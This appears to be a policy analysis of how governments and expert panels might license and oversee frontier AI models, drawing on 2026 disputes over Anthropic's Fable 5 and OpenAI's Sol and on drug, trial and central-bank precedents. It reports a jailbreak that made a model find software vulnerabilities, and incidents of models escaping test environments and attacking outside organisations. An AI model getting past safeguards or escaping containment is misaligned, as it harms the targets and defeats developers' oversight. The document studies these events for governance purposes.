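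On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and make the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

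The department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it require one company to get a licence for particular exports without first issuing a general rule. The letter cited two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

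Both were hard to justify. The department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on that ground. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

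Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argues that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

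The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reported that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tried could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. If that is right, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. But officials had to act on a new report about a model whose unrestricted version was exceptionally good at breaking into software, and restrictions lasting a few days were easier to defend than restrictions lasting eighteen.

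The government requested, rather than ordered, that OpenAI limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model Sol. OpenAI had planned a general launch for 26 June but began instead with a small group of partners, whom the government approved customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default. The company accepted the limits as the quickest path to a wide release, which the government cleared in early July.

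The Center for American Progress, a think tank, saw these events as the start of government approval for frontier releases. The government had acquired the main power of a licensing body, but companies did not know what test they had to pass, how long a decision would take or which experts would make it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. After technology leaders complained about improvised review, the administration began considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

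### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, introduced or circulated in Congress by early December 2026, that would write such powers into law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how close they come to licensing.

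| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the developer needs | Approval before release | No prior approval, but the government can block a dangerous model | To meet government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block release |
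| If the government does nothing | An advanced model stays unreleased | Release can go ahead | A model that meets the standards can go ahead |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system. Its approval criteria matter more than those in the other bills, because a model that fails them cannot be released even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which Trahan has since revised, licensed the verifiers rather than the models. Under that version, a developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

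The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest in regulating a company's work. Government evaluators would test models both before the developer used them internally and before release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to forbid fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop work almost immediately. But most of the other measures would take eighteen months to start, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

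If a federal department refuses a company permission, the company can normally challenge the decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The judges would ask whether the department had the legal power and a reasoned basis for its decision, but they would not test the model again. A company that won after a year might find that its model was already obsolete. Britain's embryo authority handles appeals better, because its appeals committee can reconsider the whole case before anyone goes to court.

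Senate negotiators were working on a separate plan in September, when the Republican John Thune was majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asking for binding standards written by the government and for states to keep the right to go further (ARI, 2026). Thune's own 2023 bill would have had companies certify for themselves that their riskiest systems met federal standards, rather than requiring a license. His influence over any new law will shrink when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

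Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, has favoured something closer to a ban. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on building new AI data centres. This would slow every developer that needs more computing power, whether or not its models are dangerous, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in the data centres it already has.

### The case for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of licensing AI models is older than these bills. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models at that time. People often call the proposal an "FDA for AI". The argument for it has four premises:

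1. Some frontier models could cause harm that is very large and hard to reverse.
2. The prospect of paying for the harm afterwards will not make developers careful enough.
3. Tests before release can pick out dangerous models well enough to justify the delay.
4. A public body will use the power to refuse better than developers would judge their own models.

If all four are true, developers should need permission. The claim about irreversible harm is strongest for models with published weights. If a model stays on the company's servers, the power to recall it might achieve much of what a licence would. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 quickly once the government ordered it to. But a recall comes too late if the model has already helped someone make a biological weapon, or has escaped its developer's control during internal use.

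The claim about liability rests on a calculation. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets plans a release that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion). But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million (0.001 × $50 billion), a twentieth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer is likely to cover a trillion dollars. Liability still works well for smaller harms, which is one reason to combine it with the power to refuse permission. The SAFE AI Act does this by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

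The claim about testing is the most doubtful. Regulators can judge a drug by whether patients in a trial live longer or have fewer symptoms, but AI developers and governments have no settled test of whether a model is safe. Anthropic conceded after the Fable dispute that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

Even a fairly good test would make many mistakes if dangerous models are rare. Suppose one model in forty is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of forty models, it would on average fail 0.9 dangerous ones and 3.9 safe ones, so about four refusals in five would be mistaken. If a dangerous release does harm D and a mistaken refusal does harm C, the test is still worth using when 0.9D is greater than 3.9C, or when D is more than about 4.3 times C. D would be far larger than that for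 a model that could help to cause a pandemic, but it might not be for one that finds minor software flaws.

Reactor regulators had no settled test in 1956 either. The committee that reviewed the Fermi reactor found that the applicant had not produced enough evidence of safety, which is a sufficient reason to refuse in a licensing system, even without proof of danger. But if a regulator required proof that a model would never cause serious harm, no developer could provide it, and the licence would become a ban. A regulator could avoid that by asking narrower questions, as the embryo authority does. For example, it could ask how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do with other models. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks in a similar way, by the capability gained, its breadth, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easily the technique can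 be found. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable jailbreak would have scored very low on capability gained. A regulator that remained unsure could also license a model for a few trusted users first, as happened with Sol.

A public body might also use the power badly. Licensing can protect established companies from new ones that can't afford the tests. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the drug law of 1962 had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching Americans each year. Other economists replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the lost drugs were of little use. A licence for AI could exempt smaller developers, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act reserved independent verification for very large ones. This protects a university laboratory, but a new company that wants to compete at the frontier would still have to pay for the process.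 That cost may be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The delay matters more, especially for companies with foreign competitors. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model in July, David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval.

Capture is a more serious danger, because the companies know the most about what should be tested. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological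 weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The word "imminent" is a large part of the problem, since a regulator can seldom show before release that a catastrophe is close. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The company may sincerely have wanted to prevent a repeat of June, but a threshold that protects developers from arbitrary orders also blocks justified ones.

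Leaving decisions to developers does not solve this problem, because a developer judging its own model has a stronger interest in the answer than any regulator it might influence. If the government did the testing, evaluators would at least not depend on the companies for their pay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. However, a president might use approvals to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Published criteria, a right of appeal and protection of regulators from dismissal would make that harder.

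The institute was commenting on a proposed review that could not block a release and would lapse at a deadline. It warned that such a requirement would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. An overworked agency would let models through unexamined, as the FDA could with drugs under the 1938 law. Under full licensing, models would instead queue for approval, and the companies waiting would have a strong reason to lobby Congress to give the agency more staff or to take away its power to refuse.

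## What obliges a body to act: alerts, deadlines and stopping rules

A committee with strong powers may still do nothing if someone else decides when it can use them. The FDA has sent fewer and fewer drugs to its advisers, and it did not have to overrule anyone to do so. The American reactor safety committee is harder to bypass, because by law every application for a power reactor must go to it.

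A trigger is the event or request that brings a case before a body. Some triggers are automatic, such as a licence application, while others depend on a person choosing to report a concern. A deadline is the time by which the body, or whoever receives its advice, must act. A deadline means little without a default, which is what happens if nobody decides in time. A stopping rule sets out in advance which results should end work already under way.

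### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and heavier duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. The Act also creates a Scientific Panel of outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 members on 1 June 2026, for two-year terms. The panel advises the AI Office on how to test and classify models, and can raise a case itself by sending the Office a "qualified alert".

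Article 90 of the Act allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level, for example because the model could escape from the servers it runs on. The panel can also issue an alert if a model seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert on this second ground can lead the Commission to designate the model formally, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

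Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a panel member can start preparing an alert without anyone's permission (Article 7), though the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested (Article 9). Getting evidence is harder, because a request for a company's documents must come from a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a particular task, and needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members (Article 15). The AI Office can still refuse the request, but must explain why (Article 16). A member with only a suspicion would probably have to rely on published information and on what people inside the company chose to reveal.

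A simple majority of the members must then support the alert (Article 18). With all 60 seats filled, that means at least 31 votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting against, unless the panel's own rules treat silence as agreement.

The AI Office has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert (Article 19). The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the Office can delay that by asking for more information. Frances Kelsey used a similar rule at the FDA to keep thalidomide off the American market. In the EU the same tactic would favour the company, because its model would stay on the market while the Office waited.

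If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It then has several options:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information by a deadline.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
- Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply with the Act, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

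The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one of these requests up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An alert from the panel obliges the AI Office to consider a risk, but the panel cannot force an investigation or restrict a model. Three of its members would advise the Commission on any measures. The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert. In this respect the panel is weaker than America's nuclear weapons safety board, whose recommendations the energy secretary can reject only by refusing twice in writing.

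### The escaped agents of 2026

The public record shows no alert from the panel by early December 2026, although there had been an obvious subject for one that year. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

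The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and used them that month to question leading developers about security (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

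On 9 October the AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control of models, AI that improves itself, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to companies. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

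So the experts influenced the inquiry without issuing a formal alert. An alert would probably have added little, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents. It would matter more if the Office had missed a danger or was reluctant to confront a company. The panel has not yet publicly faced that situation.

The Commission had once expected to depend on alerts. The rules for model providers took effect a year before its power to enforce them, and *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel in the meantime. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

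Even a prompt alert achieves little if the law doesn't cover the event. The EU AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers model testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. People quoted in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) said the Commission might argue that the escapes show a failure to assess risk, and they expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was studying the replies. An open letter described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) urged EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, removal from the market and fines could follow.

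### Data monitoring committees

In many clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians examines the results at planned intervals, so its review depends less on anyone's willingness to complain. The doctors running the trial and the company sponsoring it usually cannot see these interim results. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is doing harm, if it works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong, or if the trial has no realistic chance of giving an answer. The sponsor makes the final decision, but it would struggle to defend giving patients a drug that the committee had called dangerous.

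The simplest stopping rule would be to stop as soon as the difference between the groups is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the treatments were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large no more than one time in twenty. But the risk of a false alarm grows with every look at the data. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that it reaches about 14 per cent with five looks and about 19 per cent with ten. If each of the five looks used a separate set of patients, the risk would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). It is lower in a real trial because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results overlap.

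Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence at the early looks. The Haybittle-Peto limit, from the 1970s, allows an early stop only for a result that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand, and uses roughly the ordinary 5 per cent level for the final analysis. Four early looks can add at most 0.4 percentage points (4 × 0.1) to the risk of a false alarm.

The O'Brien-Fleming limit, from 1979, starts out much stricter and relaxes as patients accumulate. It is expressed in standard errors, a unit for how much a result would vary by chance. At look k out of K, the difference between the groups must exceed C × √(K/k) standard errors, where C is about 2.04 for five looks. The threshold falls from 2.04 × √5 = 4.56 standard errors at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

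The table shows how small the probability of a chance result (the p-value) must be before each rule says to stop.

| Look | 5 per cent every time | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0413 |
| Overall chance of a false alarm | about 14% | just over 5% | 5% |

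The Haybittle-Peto rule is easier to explain, while the O'Brien-Fleming rule makes it almost impossible to stop a trial based on its first few patients. Committees treat either rule as a guide, not an order, and many require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. They set the rule in advance because people who have seen a promising result can easily persuade themselves that it is strong enough. Even with a good rule, trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate how well the treatment works, because they are more likely to stop when chance has inflated the results.

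### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats, reasoning that this would prevent some of these deaths. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this reasoning. Patients entered the main comparison with a placebo only if the drugs had first suppressed their extra beats, so the trial selected those who seemed most likely to benefit.

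The trial's designers had planned to test only whether the drugs helped. Before seeing any results, the monitoring board added a limit for harm. When it first reviewed the data, in September 1988, the board knew the two groups only by code letters, and it let the trial continue. By the following spring, the gap between the groups' results had widened. The board found out which group was which, and in April 1989 it recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute agreed.

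After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as intended but more than doubled the death rate. The institute kept testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial too in 1991, after more patients died in their first two weeks on the drug than without it.

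The board's independence and its limit for harm both helped, but the choice of what to measure mattered at least as much. A committee that had counted extra heartbeats would have seen a great success and might have stopped the trial early to give everyone the drugs.

### Capability thresholds in AI

AI companies' safety frameworks contain stopping rules of a sort. As in a clinical trial, the company sets limits before it sees the results. These limits are capability thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has promised to strengthen safeguards before releasing it and, in some cases, before developing it further.

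Tests of AI models are much less reliable than a count of deaths. A model's score depends on how skilfully the testers prompt it, which tools they provide and how long they try, and some models can tell that they are being tested. The tests also measure danger only indirectly, through what a model knows or can do in a laboratory exercise, because nobody can wait to see whether it causes a catastrophe. One sensible response is to act before the evidence is conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for weapons risk, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

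A company's own staff usually read the results and its managers decide how to respond, sometimes with a further check, such as OpenAI's safety committee, which can delay a release. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks companies to say who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides assurance that the controls work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these people must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This division of work makes it harder for one manager to approve a model without proper scrutiny. But most of these people still work for the developer, unlike the members of a data monitoring committee, who do not work for the drug company.

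A developer that can see the test results can keep making small changes to a model and retesting it until it passes. Suppose the test misses a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If the results were independent, a model that remained dangerous would have a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, of passing at least once in five attempts. The real figure would be lower, because the versions resemble one another. Repeated looks at the data in a clinical trial produce too many alarms, whereas repeated testing here produces too few. An outside committee could count every attempt and set a stricter standard for passing after each failure.

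The companies can also change their own limits. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its new security standard had to protect against. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such changes may be justified. A threshold written two years before a model exists will probably be badly drafted in places, and a company that could never revise one would have a strong reason to keep its promises vague. The CAST board also changed its rule, but before it had seen any results. A developer that revises a threshold when a model is almost ready usually has a good idea of which version of the threshold the model would pass.

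### Keeping pace with releases

The EU panel's first months partly support the common objection that AI moves too fast for expert committees. Anthropic released Fable 5 eight days after the Commission appointed the panel, and by the end of the month the American government had restricted the model and cleared it again. The panel held its special meeting on loss of control in October and first met in person on 23 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement.

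But meetings need not take long. The CAST board could recommend stopping after a single meeting because statisticians had been collecting the data throughout and the board had already agreed which results would worry it. An AI committee could work the same way if permanent staff tested models during training and a few members were always on call. In an emergency, a small duty group could issue a provisional alert instead of waiting for 31 votes from 60 part-time experts. The alert would lapse unless the full panel confirmed it within a few days.

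The speed of AI is a bigger problem for the limits themselves. A new model may be dangerous in a way nobody listed, or a test may become so easy that every model gets the same result. A committee therefore needs some power to act on dangers outside its list. This makes its decisions less predictable for companies, which was one of Anthropic's complaints about the government's treatment of Fable 5.

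Governments could also slow releases to a pace that reviewers can manage. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a 30-day review, which would be shorter than drug approval but longer than the whole Fable dispute. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace the development of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

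### When the time runs out

Deadlines protect applicants from indefinite delay, but they can make reviewers careless. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the FDA has promised to complete most reviews by a target date. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed the data and the researchers had to publish corrected figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A drug is not automatically approved when the FDA misses its deadline. An agency working under that rule would face even more pressure.

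The best default for when a review deadline passes depends partly on who can cause the delay. If the developer may then proceed with its model, it gains by sending documents late or in a confusing form, so the review period should start only when the file is complete. If the developer must keep waiting, the reviewers can stall with few consequences for themselves. Requiring them to publish reasons for every extension would discourage this.

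The case for waiting also depends on whether anyone can undo the decision, so it is strongest for published weights, which can't be recalled. Internal use is harder to classify. A company can switch off a model that only its staff are using, but the escapes of 2026 happened during testing, before a decision to release would have triggered a review.

Under the EU's alert procedure, a model stays available while the AI Office decides how to respond. Legislators could reverse that default for the most serious alerts. For example, if two-thirds of the panel agreed, the provider might have to stop accepting new users for two weeks unless the Commission lifted the restriction. If the alert were mistaken, the company would lose two weeks of new business, which many experts might consider acceptable if the danger were grave enough. But companies and governments would have much more reason to care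 about who sat on the panel.

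## Protection from dismissal and political pressure

A government that dislikes a panel's decisions can leave its powers alone and replace its members. Independence from government is protection against this, and it has several parts. It depends on who appoints the members, how long they serve, who can remove them and for what cause, who controls their budget, and who sets their goal. A body may have some of these protections without the others, as two central banks and an American vaccine committee show. (Panels that companies appoint or pay for face other pressures.)

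| | US Federal Reserve Board | Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (outside members) | US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | President, with Senate consent | Chancellor (finance minister) | Health secretary |
| Term | 14 years | 3 years, renewable once | Up to 4 years |
| Who can remove | President, for cause | The Bank, with the chancellor's consent, for long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness | Health secretary, at will |
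| Budget | Its own income | The Bank's income | Health department |
| Who sets the goal | Congress, in general terms | Chancellor, as a number | Health secretary, through the committee's charter |

Long terms protect members partly by limiting how many seats one leader can fill. The Federal Reserve has seven governors, and one governor's term ends every two years. If nobody left early, a president would fill two seats in a four-year term and reach a majority of four only in the final year of a second term. But governors often leave early, which gives presidents more influence.

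### Why governments give up control of interest rates

Central banks are the best-measured case of independence, because many countries have them and inflation is easy to measure. The usual argument for protecting them is a formal version of the case for credible commitment. It starts from a problem economists call time inconsistency, which is that a promise that is sensible to make may not be sensible to keep. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon built a simple model of it in 1983.

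Suppose a government wants to minimise

π²/2 − 4(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, both in per cent. The first term is the harm that inflation does. The second is the benefit of a surprise, since prices that rise faster than wages make workers cheaper to hire.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps its promise, its score is 0, where lower is better. If it creates 4 per cent inflation instead, its score is 8 − 16 = −8, so it is tempted to break the promise. People can see this, so they expect 4 per cent inflation and demand wages to match. Zero inflation would then cause a recession and give a score of 16, while 4 per cent would give 8. The government therefore chooses 4 per cent, which creates no extra jobs and leaves it worse off than if it could have bound itself to zero.

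A central banker who gave no weight to the gains from surprise inflation would choose zero inflation, and people would believe it. But Kenneth Rogoff pointed out in 1985 that someone who cares only about inflation will do too little when an oil shock or a banking crisis throws people out of work. He recommended appointing a central banker who disliked inflation more than the public did but still gave some weight to employment.

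### The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee

British chancellors set interest rates until May 1997, when Gordon Brown handed the decision to the Bank of England days after Labour won a general election. Under a 1998 law, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee decides the interest rate needed to meet it. The target has been 2 per cent since late 2003.

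The committee has nine members: the governor, three deputy governors, the Bank's chief economist and four outsiders. A Treasury official may attend and speak but not vote. Each member has one vote, and the governor breaks ties. The governor can be outvoted, as Mervyn King was in August 2005, when he and three others voted to hold rates and five members voted to cut them.

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the committee will do about it. The chancellor can also direct the committee in extreme economic circumstances, though no chancellor has done so, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it.

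Investors seem to have believed the promise. Within weeks of Brown's announcement, the long-term inflation rate implied by bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point. But independence did not prevent inflation from reaching 11.1 per cent in October 2022, after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Critics said the committee had raised rates too late. They could not blame the chancellor for that as they would have blamed earlier chancellors.

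### Does independence lower inflation?

In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known test of whether countries with more independent central banks have lower inflation. They averaged two existing indices of independence into a score from 1 (least independent) to 4 (most independent). The indices were based on laws about matters such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank must lend to the government. Alesina and Summers compared the scores of 16 rich countries with their inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had average inflation of about 3 per cent. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6 per cent, and Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5 per cent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation appeared to have no economic downside.

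Sixteen countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation might produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. German voters who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might also have punished any government that let prices rise, whether or not the central bank was legally independent. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they accounted for other features, such as openness to trade.

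The law may also be a poor guide to practice. A 1992 study of 72 countries by Alex Cukierman and two colleagues found that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. How often the governor lost the job was a better predictor of inflation in developing countries. A government can leave a strong statute in place and still get its way by replacing the governor it protects, though high inflation can also lead to governors losing their jobs.

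Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in 2010 and found that researchers had been more likely to publish results that favoured central bank independence, but that a real effect remained after correcting for this. More recently, Thomas Drechsel used records of meetings between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials to study political pressure short of dismissal. He estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Richard Nixon's in the early 1970s would raise prices by roughly 7 per cent over the following decade without a lasting gain in output. That estimate relies heavily on one president, but it fits the theory well. These studies make it likely that independence reduces inflation, though how much depends on whether politicians respect it.

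### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its advice has unusual force, because most American health insurers must cover a vaccine once the CDC adopts the committee's recommendation, and its votes decide which vaccines a federal programme buys for poorer children. But its members had almost no protection from dismissal when Kennedy, the health secretary, removed all 17 in June 2025.

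Kennedy said the old members had too many conflicts of interest and that the public needed a clean start. He also pointed out that the previous administration had appointed all of them, and that the new one could not have named a majority until 2028 without dismissals. By mid-September he had named 13 replacements, many of whom had made unfounded claims about vaccines or shared anti-vaccine rhetoric, according to *CDC panel votes to change MMRV, COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (Becker's Hospital Review).

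That month the new committee voted unanimously to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccination for everyone aged 65 and over, and to endorse it only after a consultation with a health professional. It also moved to limit a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine in children under four. TechTarget reported that the members had no new data to support the changes. A proposal to require a prescription for COVID-19 vaccines split the committee six to six and failed on the chair's vote, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy's vaccine advisory panel upends shot recommendations* (2025). The committee also reversed one vote overnight and postponed another on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, a recommendation it later weakened. CIDRAP's *CDC advisers weaken COVID vaccine recommendations but stop short of requiring prescriptions* called the proceedings "choppy and sometimes chaotic".

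The CDC changed some vaccine recommendations without going through the committee, both before and after Kennedy replaced its members. In May 2025, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. In January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025, at first only over the May order. In November they also challenged the committee's replacement, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026). On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour. He found that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be balanced, by choosing "distinctly unqualified" people. He blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and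 suspended the January changes. Of those changes, he wrote that "The Government bypassed ACIP [the committee]", according to Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Changes to U.S. Vaccine Advisory System*.

The ruling removed the disputed members but left the country without a working committee. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported that the committee had not met since and lacked a quorum to make recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. The government appealed only the block on appointments. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that Kennedy could not safely name anyone else while a judge might block them too. The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, doubted that Murphy had explained why the law allowed him to bar the appointees. An ally of Kennedy quoted in Newsday objected that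 no judge had ever put his own judgement above the panel's, even though the earlier members had been "incredibly conflicted".

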